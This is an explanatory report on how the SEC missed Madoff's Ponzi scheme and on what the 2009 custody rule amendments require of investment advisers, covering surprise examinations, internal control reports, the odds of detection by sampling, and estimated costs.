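In 2005, the New York examiners collected account statements and trade confirmations from Madoff's firm. For Report No. 468, the consultants compared these documents with records from FINRA (the NASD's successor), DTC and the clearing house NSCC.

Fairfield Sentry's confirmations gave its holdings on 31 January 2005. The consultants reversed the last few days' trades to work out what the fund should have held on 26 January, and looked at 14 large companies from the S&P 100. According to the confirmations, the fund owned 35,682,300 shares in these companies. DTC's records showed that Madoff's entire firm held 90,200.

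The gap is even wider than it looks, because Madoff's firm also needed shares for its own business as a market maker. It bought and sold shares on its own account so that other brokers always had someone to trade with. The consultants thought that most of the 90,200 shares were for that business, and clients may well have owned none of them.

This test would not have worked on the two Kingate funds. Their statements for March 2005 showed Madoff opening a position in each of dozens of stocks and closing it the same day, so they listed no overnight holdings for DTC to check. The consultants compared trading volume instead. On 14 March the two funds' statements showed purchases and sales of 1,643,600 Oracle shares, but Madoff's firm had reported only about 136,850 to the market that day for all its business.

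| What the consultants compared | According to Madoff's paperwork | According to outside records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held in 14 companies, 26 January 2005 | 35,682,300 for one feeder fund | 90,200 for the whole firm (DTC) | 396 to 1 |
| Oracle shares traded, 14 March 2005 | 1,643,600 for two funds | About 136,850 for the whole firm (reports to Nasdaq) | 12 to 1 |

Oracle was the most extreme case, but the funds' volume was at least twice the firm's reported volume for all 14 stocks on all four days tested. In an honest firm, the reported volume would have been larger, because it also included the market-making trades and those of every other client. The Nasdaq reports omitted some trades that the firm made through other trading systems, but NSCC's records should have included most of these, and they led to the same conclusion.

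### Would one check have been enough?

Kotz told the Senate that, in his consultants' opinion, the data requested in the unsent NASD letter would have revealed the Ponzi scheme. The consultants were more careful in their own report, calling the discrepancy in volume a significant red flag that would probably have led to the discovery of the scheme "with further inquiry". Their version is better, because Madoff could still have given some answers in 2005.

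Madoff had told the New York examiners that he traded for institutional clients in Europe before the US market opened, and the US records left out European trades. This would have been a weak excuse. London opened at 4 a.m. New York time and Nasdaq's system accepted reports from 8 a.m., so he would have had to do all the missing trading in those four hours. Few people traded US shares in Europe then, and he claimed to trade several hundred thousand shares a day in each of many companies. But the SEC would still have needed information from European firms or regulators to disprove his story.

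European trading would not have explained why the shares were missing from DTC, since a firm has to keep its clients' shares somewhere, wherever it buys them. Madoff would have had to name a foreign custodian for them. Barclays was the obvious candidate, and it had already reported an inactive account. So in 2005 the SEC probably needed two outside checks, one with DTC and one with Barclays's British affiliate or whichever custodian Madoff named next.

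The result of a check would also have depended on the day chosen. On some days Fairfield Sentry's whole portfolio was supposedly in Treasury bills. US and foreign depositories can both hold these, so an examiner could not easily have got a complete total for Madoff's firm. The firm also owned some real government securities, bought with clients' spare cash. An examiner who chose one of those days might have found real Treasury bills and been falsely reassured.

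Madoff gave up most of these excuses on 19 May 2006, when he testified that all his advisory clients' trades cleared through one DTC account. He could no longer say that the shares were in London. If the SEC had asked DTC about a day on which the statements showed shares, and the answer had resembled the one for January 2005, the SEC would have had proof that he had lied to investigators about assets worth billions of dollars. The claim that one check would have been enough is therefore right for 2006 but somewhat overstated for the earlier examinations.

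It also assumes that staff would have acted on the answer. The SEC received two outside replies that should have worried it, one from Barclays in 2005 and one from the NASD about options in 2006. Either reply could have had an innocent explanation, but the SEC dropped both without trying to find out.

Clients could not have made these checks themselves. Only the SEC, FINRA, Nasdaq and the clearing organisations could see the trading data, and the feeder funds and their auditors had no right to ask for it. Many private firms still worked out from what they could see, such as the options volume, that investing with Madoff was unwise, though they could not prove anything.

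Madoff made a point of telling hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, which reassured some of them. The failed examinations therefore helped him bring in new money.

### Why nobody made the check

The simplest explanation is that the SEC sent the wrong people. It had separate groups of examiners for broker-dealers and investment advisers, and broker-dealer examiners handled Madoff. Managers later acknowledged that the adviser group would have known to verify returns and the custody of the assets. Neither team that examined Madoff had a branch chief, the manager who would normally supervise the work on site, so junior examiners were often alone with him.

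The SEC's examiners also deferred to Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq who had served on SEC advisory committees. He became angry when the New York examiners asked for certain documents, and the consultants thought that his anger and secrecy should have made the examiners more suspicious. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators staff were "too trusting" and that many just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. Examiners who thought this way could hear contradictory answers from him and keep looking for a lesser offence.

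The examination office had no formal procedure for handling complaints, so nobody was responsible for getting the hedge fund manager's questions answered. Several warnings also cast doubt on whether Madoff's auditor was independent, but neither examination team pursued this or referred it to another agency.

The SEC also blamed a shortage of staff. It had about 790 examination staff for some 11,300 advisers, 8,000 mutual funds and 5,000 broker-dealers, or roughly 30 firms each, according to *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* by its enforcement and examination chiefs (Khuzami and Walsh, 2009). That explains why the SEC left many firms unexamined. It is a poor excuse in Madoff's case, because the SEC examined him twice in two years, and an email to DTC would have taken less time than interviewing him.

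Many people suspected corruption, partly because of Eric Swanson. He was an assistant director in the Washington examination office, his name is at the bottom of the unsent NASD letter, and he later married Madoff's niece Shana. The inspector general's staff searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people, many of them under oath. They found no evidence that Swanson's relationship had influenced the examinations, that anyone who worked on Madoff had an improper connection with him, or that senior officials had interfered. However, the SEC's email archive had substantial gaps, and a contractor could be expected to fill them only partly. The New York office, the enforcement division and the examiners of 1992 all made much the same mistake as Swanson's office, so corruption is not needed to explain what happened.

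### What the SEC changed

The consultants made 37 recommendations, and the examination office agreed to all of them. One would require examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with an outside party such as DTC whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud. Others would give examiners direct access to the clearing organisations' databases and require staff to tell the office's director about any complaint not assessed within 30 days.

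By September 2009 the SEC already required more verification. Khuzami and Walsh told the Senate that examiners now had to use outside checks routinely and contact custodians and customers where appropriate. A third of the examiners had enrolled in training for fraud examiners. The New York office had begun sending joint teams of broker-dealer and adviser specialists to some firms, and staff could call a hotline if a firm tried to intimidate them. The enforcement division was setting up five specialised units, including one for asset managers, and a central office to sort the hundreds of thousands of tips the SEC received each year.

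Much of this was still only planned. In December the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained to the SEC's chairman that the agency had been "sluggish" in acting on the inspector general's recommendations across a wide range of subjects. The group counted hundreds that were outstanding (POGO, 2009).

With 30 firms for every member of staff, most advisers would go years without a visit, however good the examiners were. In May 2009 the SEC therefore proposed that advisers with custody of client assets should hire independent accountants to verify those assets every year. Advisers using their own firm or an affiliate as custodian would also have to pay for an outside review of the custodian's safeguards.

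## What do the 2009 custody rule amendments require?

The SEC adopted the amendments on 30 December 2009, and they took effect on 12 March 2010. They apply to advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be. The rule makes it a fraudulent practice for an adviser to have custody of client assets without meeting a list of conditions, so an adviser can break the rule without stealing anything. In its May 2009 proposal, the SEC cited its recent case against the Nutmeg Group, an adviser it accused of taking more than $4 million from clients. The SEC also alleged that the firm had not used a qualified custodian or had a surprise examination.

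The proposal would have required every adviser with custody to undergo a surprise examination each year. The SEC received more than 1,300 comment letters, and about 1,100 of them were form letters or near copies from smaller advisory firms. It then added exceptions, which cut the number of advisers facing an examination from an estimated 9,575 to 1,859.

### Who has custody

The 2003 definition of custody still applies, so an adviser with authority to withdraw a client's assets has custody even if it never uses that authority.

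The main addition concerns related persons, which are firms or people that control the adviser, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Suppose a holding company owns both an advisory firm and a brokerage, and the brokerage holds the shares of the advisory firm's clients. Under the amendments, the advisory firm has custody of those shares, even if none of its own staff can access them. It does not have custody of other assets that those clients keep at the brokerage without its advice.

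SEC staff letters going back to at least 1978 had let an adviser say it lacked custody if the affiliate holding client assets operated separately. The SEC withdrew those letters where they conflicted with the new definition of custody, reasoning that an adviser may have enough influence over a related firm to gain access to the assets.

An employee's authority over a client's assets can also give the firm custody. If an employee becomes trustee for one of the firm's clients, the firm may have custody of the trust, and many firms forbid their staff to serve in such roles. But the firm does not have custody if the employee was appointed because of a family tie, for example as executor of an aunt's estate.

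### A custodian that reports to the client

An adviser with custody of client assets must keep them with a qualified custodian. The assets must be either in a separate account in each client's name or in an account in the adviser's name, as the clients' agent or trustee, that holds only clients' assets. If the adviser opens the account, it must tell the client in writing who the custodian is and how the custodian holds the assets.

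The custodian must then send each client a statement at least once a quarter, listing the holdings at the end of the period and every transaction during it. The adviser must make "due inquiry" to satisfy itself that this happens, which it can do by receiving a copy of the statement sent to the client. The SEC explained that checking that statements are available on the custodian's website isn't enough, because that doesn't show that the custodian sent them or that clients looked at them.

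Before 2010, an adviser could send the quarterly statements itself if it had a surprise examination, but the SEC abolished this option. A few commenters wanted to keep it for clients who did not want a custodian to know their affairs. The SEC thought contracts could protect confidentiality and that, after the recent frauds, statements direct from the custodian were worth much more. A client who doesn't want the statements can name a representative to receive them. The representative must have no control relationship with the adviser and must not have had a material business relationship with it in the past two years.

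Many advisers also send their own reports, which must now urge clients to compare them with the custodian's statements. An adviser planning to steal might try to prevent that comparison by changing a client's address at the custodian. The SEC therefore suggested that an adviser's chief compliance officer check a sample of the custodian's addresses against the firm's own. It also suggested requiring more than one employee to approve any transfer out of a client's account.

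### The surprise examination

An independent accountant must verify the client assets in the adviser's custody once each calendar year. The accountant chooses the date, varies it from year to year and gives the adviser no warning. If the accountant came every December, an adviser that had taken $1 million from a client in March could borrow that amount for a few weeks and pass the check.

The adviser and the accountant must sign an agreement that requires the accountant to report to the SEC. The accountant must notify the agency within one business day of finding a material discrepancy, and must file a certificate describing the examination within 120 days of the examination date. If the accountant resigns or is dismissed, they must file a statement within four business days explaining any problems with the examination's scope or procedure that contributed to the departure. Some commenters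 wanted these statements kept from the public, at least when the accountant left for an innocent reason. The SEC refused, partly because seeing an adviser repeatedly change accountants gives clients a reason to ask why.

By 2009 the SEC had evidence that custodians' statements alone did not always deter theft. It had brought several cases alleging that advisers had stolen assets held by independent custodians. In one, the co-founder of an advisory firm allegedly took more than $6 million and falsified clients' statements. The SEC wanted "another set of eyes" on the assets because an accountant might notice a theft that clients had missed.

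The amended rule also requires the examination to cover certain privately offered securities, such as a stake in a private company that is recorded only in that company's books. Accountants could previously leave these out, and advisers do not have to keep them with a qualified custodian. Commenters correctly argued that such securities are hard to steal because a transfer needs the issuer's consent, but a client may have only the adviser's word that the investment exists. The accountant must now confirm it with the issuer.

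### When the adviser or an affiliate is the custodian

In a surprise examination, the accountant relies partly on the custodian's confirmation of what it holds. If the custodian is the adviser's own firm or an affiliate, that confirmation comes from the people under examination or their colleagues. Besides Madoff's, the SEC had two other large recent cases of this kind. It alleged that a broker-dealer and an affiliated adviser in the WG Trading case had misappropriated as much as $554 million of the $667 million clients had invested. It also alleged that an affiliated bank, broker-dealer and group of advisers had colluded in Stanford International Bank's $8 billion fraud.

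The SEC considered requiring advisers to use an independent custodian but decided only to encourage it. An adviser that acts as qualified custodian for its clients, or uses a related person as one, must obtain an internal control report every year. In the report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's safeguards exist, are well designed and worked throughout the year. The report covers areas such as how the custodian opens accounts, authorises transactions, records income and reports to clients.

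An adviser that is its own custodian must get its first control report within six months of becoming subject to the requirement, and its first surprise examination within six months after that. Because the report comes first, the accountant conducting the examination has some basis for deciding how far to trust the custodian's confirmations.

Because senior staff could agree to ignore the custodian's procedures, the accountant must also verify that the custodian has reconciled its clients' funds and securities with the records of an unaffiliated custodian. For US shares this would usually be DTC, whose records show whether the custodian has enough shares to cover all its clients' accounts.

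The original proposal listed reconciliation only as a possible subject for the report. The SEC made verification compulsory in the final rule because standard reports on a custodian's controls did not necessarily include it, and because it regarded outside records as a critical check on collusion. The accountant can verify the reconciliation in either of two ways:

- The accountant can ask the unaffiliated custodian directly to confirm a sample of the holdings.
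- The accountant can check that the data the custodian used in its own reconciliation came from the unaffiliated custodian and that nobody altered it.

It is safer for an accountant to get records directly from their source, because an accountant who starts from the custodian's copy has to rule out forgery. SEC examiners faced the same risk in 1992, when they compared Madoff's statements with DTC records that Madoff had given them.

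Banks and brokerages objected, with some reason, that their regulators already required similar work. Most broker-dealers must count their securities every quarter, confirm the ones held elsewhere and reconcile the results with their books. An independent accountant reports on whether they do so. The SEC replied that none of the existing requirements dealt specifically with the risks of an adviser using its own firm or an affiliate to hold client assets. It allowed accountants to reuse relevant work they had done for other regulators, and it accepted reports that custodians were already commissioning for their customers.

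### Why the auditor must be open to inspection

When the adviser or a related person holds the assets, the accountants who carry out the surprise examination and write the control report must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects auditors. The same firm may do both if it meets the SEC's independence standards.

The PCAOB must regularly inspect the accounting firm as well as register it. It regularly inspects only firms that have audited at least one public company in the past three calendar years, so a firm that works only for private businesses doesn't qualify.

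Several commenters pointed out that PCAOB inspectors review audits of public companies, so they would not look at the surprise examinations or control reports that the custody rule requires. The SEC acknowledged this but still had more confidence in firms that faced inspection, and it expected "indirect benefits" for the rest of their work. This is plausible, since a firm with poor habits may show them in all its audits, but the inspections do not check the work that matters to the adviser's clients. In October 2026, the SEC cited the limited reach of PCAOB inspections when it proposed to drop the PCAOB requirement and keep the one for an independent accountant, according to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026).

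### The exceptions

An adviser that has custody only because it deducts its fees does not need a surprise examination. The main danger is that the adviser takes too much, and the client can see each deduction on the custodian's statement. Commenters also persuaded the SEC that the examination would not catch overcharging, since the accountant verifies that the assets are there but does not check the fee calculation. The SEC suggested that advisers instead test a sample of their fee calculations and have someone other than the employees who prepare the bills review them.

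Trustees asked for a similar exception, but the SEC refused because a trustee usually has broad access to everything in the trust. Some advisers had said they acted as trustees for a few existing clients as a convenience, for little or no extra money, and would stop if they had to pay for examinations. The SEC assumed that such advisers would need an examination for only about 5 percent of their clients.

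If a fund that pools investors' money has a yearly audit, its adviser needs no surprise examination of the fund's assets, and its investors need not receive the custodian's statements. The auditor must be subject to PCAOB inspection, and the fund must send its audited accounts to investors within 120 days of the end of its financial year. The SEC reasoned that the auditor already confirms that the assets exist, and tests their valuation and the adviser's performance fees. The adviser knows roughly when the audit will happen, but cannot predict which transactions the auditor will test. A fund that closes needs a final audit, because the assets are especially easy to steal while the adviser is selling them and paying out the proceeds.

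The SEC was not fully comfortable with this exception, because investors in an audited fund may go a year without outside evidence that the assets are properly held. It asked its staff to look for a remedy that would not reveal the fund's trading secrets. It also closed a loophole that let advisers who ran one fund inside another send the inner fund's accounts only to the outer fund. That no longer counts as sending them to investors.

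The last major exception is for an adviser that has custody solely because an "operationally independent" related person holds the assets. The rule presumes that related firms are not independent, and the adviser must show all of the following:

- The adviser's creditors have no claim on the client assets.
- The adviser's staff cannot get at the assets or direct them to third parties for the adviser's benefit.
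- The adviser's staff and the related firm's staff who can reach the assets do not share a supervisor.
- The adviser's staff hold no position at the related firm and do not share its premises.

Even then, other facts can defeat the claim, such as a husband managing the adviser while his wife manages the custodian. If the two firms really are separate, stealing from a client would generally require employees of both to collude, much as it would if the firms were unrelated. The SEC therefore dropped the surprise examination in such cases but kept the control report, because common ownership might still add some risk.

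The table applies these rules to four advisers. The first three use an independent custodian, and the fourth uses an affiliate that is not operationally independent.

| Duty | Only deducts fees | Is a client's trustee | Runs an audited fund | Affiliate holds the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a qualified custodian | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for certain private securities | Yes |
| Custodian sends quarterly statements | Yes | Yes | No, investors receive audited accounts | Yes |
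| Yearly surprise examination | No | Yes, of the trust's assets | No, the audit replaces it | Yes |
| Internal control report | No | No | No | Yes |
| PCAOB-inspected accountant | Not applicable | Not required | Yes, for the audit | Yes, for both checks |

The SEC expected 1,859 advisers to need an examination. Of these, 1,315 had powers, such as a trustee's, over assets at an independent custodian, and 207 ran funds without a qualifying audit. Only 337 held the assets themselves or had a related person hold them.

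### Madoff's firm under the old rule

Madoff's firm registered as an adviser in 2006, so it was subject to the 2003 version of the rule for its last two years. Registering earlier might have made little difference, because until 2003 the rule exempted advisers that were also registered broker-dealers. The SEC ended the exemption that year, explaining that such firms were qualified custodians under the new rule and no longer needed it.

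Madoff could meet the main requirements of the 2003 rule on paper. Under the version in force in 2007, any registered broker-dealer was a qualified custodian if it held client assets in customer accounts. Madoff's firm was a registered broker-dealer, and its books showed an account for each client. The adviser also needed a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sent clients quarterly statements, which Madoff had because his own staff produced them. Because the custodian sent the statements, the rule did not require a surprise examination.

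In substance, the firm broke the rule every day, but the rule did not oblige anyone outside the firm to check.

### Madoff's firm under the new rule

Madoff could have met some of the new requirements just as easily. His firm would still have been a qualified custodian and would still have sent the statements. The new line urging clients to compare the adviser's statements with the custodian's would not have helped them, because the same office wrote both.

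Madoff's fraud could probably have survived a surprise examination alone, though with more difficulty. The accountant would have asked the custodian and the clients to confirm the holdings. Madoff's firm was the custodian, and the clients would have checked the figures against its statements, so all the answers could have agreed. The unpredictable date would have made this harder, because Madoff's staff invented trades after the prices were known and in the middle of a month might not yet have decided which shares a client was supposed to own. They could have answered that everything was in Treasury bills that day, as they claimed on other dates, but they would then have had to make the later statements match.

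The internal control report would have been the real obstacle. If the 2009 rule had been in force when Madoff registered, his first report would have been due by the middle of 2007, well over a year before the collapse. The accountant would have had to verify that the firm's records agreed with those of an outside custodian. The inspector general's consultants later tested a day in January 2005, and an honest accountant who asked DTC about a day like that would have found at once that the shares were missing. A date on which the clients supposedly held Treasury bills would have been less revealing, but the report has to say whether the controls worked during the year, so the accountant has reason to test more than one day.

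Madoff could not have avoided the report by claiming operational independence, because his firm was both the adviser and the custodian. Moving his clients' accounts to an independent custodian would have removed the requirement, but he would have had to deliver the shares to that custodian.

The feeder funds show why the control report matters more than the surprise examination in a case like Madoff's. The amended rule's wording allows an adviser that manages an audited fund's account to rely on the fund's audit instead of a surprise examination. Madoff could therefore have relied on the feeder funds' auditors for much of the money he managed, provided that they met the PCAOB condition. Those auditors might have accepted confirmation of the assets from the registered broker-dealer that supposedly held them. But the SEC made clear that an adviser that holds a fund's assets still needs the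 control report, even if the fund is audited.

The funds' own managers would not have needed a control report on Madoff's firm. Neither owned the other, so the firm would have counted as an independent custodian for them. The duty to obtain a report would have fallen on Madoff, which is awkward because the rule was meant to protect people from him.

### What still depended on honest accountants

Madoff had already evaded similar checks. As a broker-dealer, his firm was subject to rules on counting and reconciling securities, and it filed audit reports that included false certifications. Another report from the same auditor, David Friehling, would have been worthless. The strongest part of the new rule in Madoff's case may therefore have been the PCAOB requirement, even though it is a weak test of quality. Friehling's small accounting firm could have written the control report only if the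 PCAOB inspected it regularly, and to qualify for regular inspection it would have needed to have audited a public company recently. Otherwise, Madoff would have had to deceive or corrupt another firm.

Madoff might have found an accountant willing to sign false reports. The rule allows the same accountant to do both the surprise examination and the control report, so one dishonest firm with a single public company among its clients could have signed everything. PCAOB inspectors would have reviewed the firm's public company audits, not its work for Madoff. A lazy accountant who took no bribe could also have missed the fraud by accepting one of the fake DTC reports that DiPascali allegedly helped to make.

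The amendments did give outsiders more information. Advisers must now state on a public form how much client money they or their related persons have custody of, for how many clients, who their accountants are and whether the PCAOB inspects those accountants. Madoff would have had to disclose that his own firm had custody of billions of dollars, or lie about it on a form that his feeder funds could read. He had already lied to SEC examiners about how many clients he had, so he might well have lied on the form too.

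The adviser keeps the control report in its files, and the SEC sees it only if its staff ask. The accountant's duty to alert the SEC within one business day applies to the surprise examination, not the control report. So if an accountant preparing the control report had written to DTC in 2007, discovered that the shares were missing and refused to sign, the rule would have required the accountant to tell the SEC only if they were also carrying out the surprise examination. Madoff would have been in breach without the report, but the SEC would still have had to notice, and its adviser specialists never visited him.

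## How does a surprise examination work, and how much theft does it catch?

In a surprise examination, an independent accountant asks the custodian and some of the adviser's clients what the clients' accounts contain, and compares the answers with the adviser's books. This should catch an adviser who has falsified most of its accounts, if the custodian is honest. An adviser who steals from a few clients out of hundreds has a fair chance of escaping detection in any one examination. It is hard to say how much theft the examinations catch in practice, because regulators' counts cover all serious breaches of the rules and don't separate theft from careless administration.

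### What the accountant does

The accountant's duties come from the written agreement with the adviser, because the custody rule binds advisers, not accountants. Accountants already used contracts for this kind of work, and the SEC estimated that an adviser would need about 15 minutes to add the required terms. The adviser picks and pays the accountant but has no say in when the examination takes place.

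The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Independent Public Accountant Engagements Performed Pursuant to Rule 206(4)-2* (2010), issued alongside the amendments, describes the procedure. It replaced 1966 guidance that required accountants to verify every client's assets, and it allows them to check a sample instead.

Suppose an adviser is trustee for 500 clients whose assets are at an independent bank, and the accountant chooses 15 March. The examination would normally go like this:

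1. The accountant asks the adviser for records of all the client assets in its custody and the names of the custodians. These should include accounts that have closed or have a zero balance, since a thief may have emptied them.
2. The accountant selects a sample of accounts and obtains records of everything that has gone into or out of them since the last examination.
3. The accountant asks the bank to confirm what each of these accounts held on 15 March. The bank must also confirm that the account is in the client's name, or in the adviser's name as agent or trustee for clients.
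4. The accountant asks the selected clients to confirm the same holdings, and what they have paid in and withdrawn since the last examination.
5. The accountant reconciles the replies with the adviser's books.

The bank and the client can expose different lies. Suppose the adviser has taken $100,000 from an account that held $1 million. If the adviser's books still show $1 million, the bank's reply of $900,000 reveals the theft. But if the adviser recorded the $100,000 as a withdrawal the client requested, the books and the bank's reply both show $900,000, and only the client can tell the accountant that the money never arrived.

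Many clients will not answer a letter from an accountant they have never heard of. The accountant should then use "alternative procedures", which the guidance doesn't specify. The accountant could look at the paperwork for the withdrawal, but an adviser willing to steal $100,000 may also be willing to forge the client's signature. The examination is therefore weakest for clients who don't open their post, and they are also the least likely to notice a theft themselves.

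Some assets have no custodian, such as a stake recorded only in a private company's register. If one is in the sample, the accountant should ask the company, or the other party to the investment, to confirm it. This works well against an adviser who has invented the investment, unless the adviser also controls the company.

A proposal by the SEC (2023) would have required accountants to verify purchases and sales of such assets promptly rather than at the yearly examination. The agency has since withdrawn the proposal without adopting it, according to Legal 500's *Keys To The Kingdom* (2026).

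If the adviser or an affiliate is the custodian, the accountant should also read the latest internal control report. If the report suggests that the custodian's information is unreliable, the accountant should consider giving a qualified or adverse opinion, or declining to give one. If the report is old, the accountant should find out whether the custodian has changed its controls since.

### What the accountant reports, and when

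The accountant has 120 days from the date chosen for the examination to file the certificate, one business day to report a material discrepancy and four business days to report a resignation or dismissal. Several commenters asked for 180 days to file the certificate, but the SEC kept the limit at 120 because those commenters had based their requests on the old procedure, in which accountants checked everything.

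A material discrepancy is any material breach of the custody rule or of the rule on keeping records of client assets, even if no money is missing. For example, an accountant who finds on a Friday that client securities are not with a qualified custodian must notify the agency by Monday.

The certificate includes an opinion on whether the adviser was keeping client assets with a qualified custodian, in the right kind of account, on the examination date. The opinion also covers whether the adviser has kept proper records since the previous examination, including a ledger for each client and a list of the clients who own each security. An adviser can pass on both points even if it has stolen from a client outside the sample.

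### The odds of finding a false account

Suppose that the adviser in the example has falsified 10 of its 500 accounts, and the accountant picks 60 at random. The first false account escapes if it is among the 440 that the accountant doesn't pick, which has a probability of 440/500. If it does, there are 439 unpicked places left among 499 accounts for the second one, and so on for all ten:

440/500 × 439/499 × 438/498 × … × 431/491 ≈ 0.275

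So there is a 27.5 percent chance that the sample contains none of the false accounts. To bring this below 5 percent, the accountant would have to check about 130 accounts, more than twice as many. But accountants come back every year, and if the adviser keeps falsifying the same accounts, each new sample is another chance to find one.

| False accounts out of 500 | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all | Chance that three yearly samples all miss them |
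|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 68% |
| 5 | 53% | 15% |
| 10 | 27.5% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 500 | 0% | 0% |

If all 500 accounts are false, a single genuine reply from the bank is enough to expose the fraud. The examination is therefore much better at catching a large Ponzi scheme than theft from one client. An adviser who falsifies only one account has a better than even chance of going undetected for five years.

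These odds assume that the accountant picks accounts at random. An accountant who favours accounts with large withdrawals or recent changes of address should do better, at least until the adviser learns what the accountant looks for.

Sampling also matters less for most advisers than the example suggests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the cost of the custody rule in *Investment Advisers* (2013). It found that the median adviser undergoing surprise examinations had custody of assets for 19 clients. An accountant can check 19 accounts without sampling. Sampling becomes a problem at large firms, a few of which reported more than a million clients.

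Checking more accounts does not help if the thief answers the accountant's confirmation letters. An accountant who writes to clients at addresses supplied by the adviser may be writing to the adviser's own post office box, and a custodian's letterhead is easy to copy. If every reply is forged, checking all 500 accounts will not reveal the theft. The same is true if the custodian is genuine but its staff are involved in the theft. To guard against forged replies, the accountant has to find the custodian's contact details independently and watch for clients who share an address.

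The accountant also can't sample an account that is missing from the list. The adviser supplies that list, which several people told GAO was a weakness of the examination. If the adviser in the example leaves out its ten false accounts and hands over the other 490, the accountant could check every one and find nothing wrong. One accounting firm told GAO that there is no infallible way to test whether the list is complete. The accountant could ask each custodian which accounts the adviser can draw on, but this would not reveal a custodian that the adviser hadn't mentioned.

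### What the examination does not test

The accountant checks that the assets exist but not what they are worth. The SEC asked for comments on whether accountants should also test valuations, and decided against it after one law firm argued that valuation went beyond custody. The lack of a valuation test hardly matters for listed shares, since anyone can look up the price. But suppose a client owns 1,000 units of a private company, worth $100 each, and the adviser reports them at $300 each. The company will truthfully confirm that the client owns 1,000 units, so the examination will find no discrepancy, even though the client's statement overstates the investment by $200,000.

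The accountant does not check the fee calculation either, so the inflated value can also hide an overcharge. If the adviser in this example charges 1 percent of the reported value, it collects $3,000 a year instead of the $1,000 it would collect on an honest valuation. The examination also does not detect losses from bad or excessive trading, because the custodian's records will match the adviser's however badly the adviser has invested.

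### Thefts from accounts at independent custodians

Many commenters told the SEC that surprise examinations would add little protection when an independent custodian held the assets and sent statements to clients. The SEC responded by citing four 2009 enforcement cases in which it alleged that advisers had stolen assets held by independent custodians. Two of the cases involved falsified client statements. One concerned the alleged theft of more than $400,000 at Stratum Wealth Management, and the other the alleged theft of more than $6 million by an advisory firm's co-founder.

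In the largest of the four cases, which was settled, the SEC alleged that the co-founder and president of an advisory firm took more than $23 million of clients' money and that the firm's chairman aided him. In the last case, the SEC alleged that Crossroads Financial Planning, acting through its president and principal owner, took at least $2.3 million. The four alleged thefts total at least $31.7 million.

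An independent custodian has little reason to refuse a payment requested by an adviser with a power of attorney or a trustee's authority, because the payment may be exactly what the client wants. The remaining protection is the custodian's statement, which depends on the client checking it. In the two cases with falsified statements, comparing them with the custodian's records would have revealed the theft, but the clients may not have received those records or may have trusted the adviser's version.

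These cases are good evidence against relying on separation and statements alone, but they don't show that surprise examinations fail, because the 2003 rule generally excused an adviser from the examination if the custodian sent statements to clients. The $400,000 came from one client's account, so an examination that sampled 60 of a firm's 500 clients would probably have missed the theft. At a firm with 19 clients, the accountant would probably have checked that account, and whether the examination caught the theft would have depended on the client's reply.

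Because an accountant comes only once a year, the SEC also suggested controls for advisers to use between visits. *Surprise! SEC Approves Amendments to the Custody Rule*, by Dioguardi and Braddock, notes that these include background and credit checks on employees with access to client assets. Advisers could also let only a few employees deal with custodians and rotate them from time to time. These controls could stop a dishonest employee but would do little against an owner, and most of the thefts the SEC cited allegedly involved someone at the top of the firm.

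### What the examinations cost

In its original proposal, the SEC estimated that a surprise examination would cost $8,100 on average. Commenters thought this far too low. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, suggested $20,000 to $300,000 for each of its members, and a survey by a securities industry group produced an average of $200,000, with one firm expecting more than $1 million. The SEC replied that these figures assumed accountants would check every account, including those where the adviser only deducted its fees. But it raised its own estimates substantially and divided the advisers into three groups:

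| Type of adviser | Number | Estimated yearly fee for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds client assets itself or through a related person | 337 | $125,000 | $42.1 million |
| Other, with more clients than average | 262 | $20,000 | $5.2 million |
| Other, with fewer clients than average | 1,260 | $10,000 | $12.6 million |
| All | 1,859 | | $60.0 million |

The SEC expected the examinations to cover about 956,000 clients, at an average cost of roughly $63 per client. The cost was about $54 per client covered for the 337 advisers in the first row and about $101 for the others, because the SEC assumed that the others had custody for only 5 percent of their clients. Advisers in the two lower groups had an average of 806 clients, so an adviser could have several hundred clients and still fall into the bottom group. According to GAO's summary of the SEC's estimates, only about 73 of the advisers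 facing an examination were legally defined as small entities.

Internal control reports cost more, an average of $250,000 a year by the SEC's estimate. The SEC expected accountants to produce 252 of them, for a total of $63 million. Although 337 advisers needed a report, some custodians already had a suitable one and others served several related advisers. The estimated accountants' fees for the reports and examinations together came to about $123 million a year. The SEC's previous estimate of accounting fees under the custody rule was $281,000.

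The SEC expected some advisers to avoid these costs by moving client assets to an independent custodian. It counted 396 advisers that held client assets themselves or through a related person, and assumed that 15 percent of them would make the move.

GAO later collected the actual prices of 12 advisers' latest surprise examinations, which ranged from $3,500 to $31,000. To choose the advisers, it divided the roughly 1,300 who reported surprise examinations in December 2012 into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median in number of clients and in assets under custody. It then picked advisers near the middle of each group for assets, and interviewed eight of them and the accountants of the other four.

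This fits the SEC's estimates for ordinary advisers fairly well. It doesn't test the $125,000 estimate, because GAO's method left out the largest firms, as GAO acknowledged. Twelve advisers are also too few to give a reliable average, and prices varied a lot even within a group. In one of the four groups, examinations cost from $3,500 to $16,000. Accounting firms told GAO that their clients might pay from $25,000 to $500,000 for internal control reports.

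The accountant's fee is only part of the cost. One adviser told GAO that it had hired a law firm to interpret the amended rule and had also hired a part-time employee, who spent six months working out which accounts were in its custody. Another said its staff spent considerable time every year explaining the business to the accountant and answering clients' questions about the examination.

### What the accountants and the SEC found

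The amendments greatly increased the number of examinations. In 2008, 190 advisers had one. By April 2013, 1,321 of the 4,446 advisers with custody were subject to them, according to GAO figures reported by BenefitsPRO (2013). These figures leave out advisers who only deducted fees. Another 2,956 did not have examinations, many because they ran audited funds, and 169 had an exception for using an operationally independent custodian. The 1,321 was well below the 1,859 the SEC had expected.

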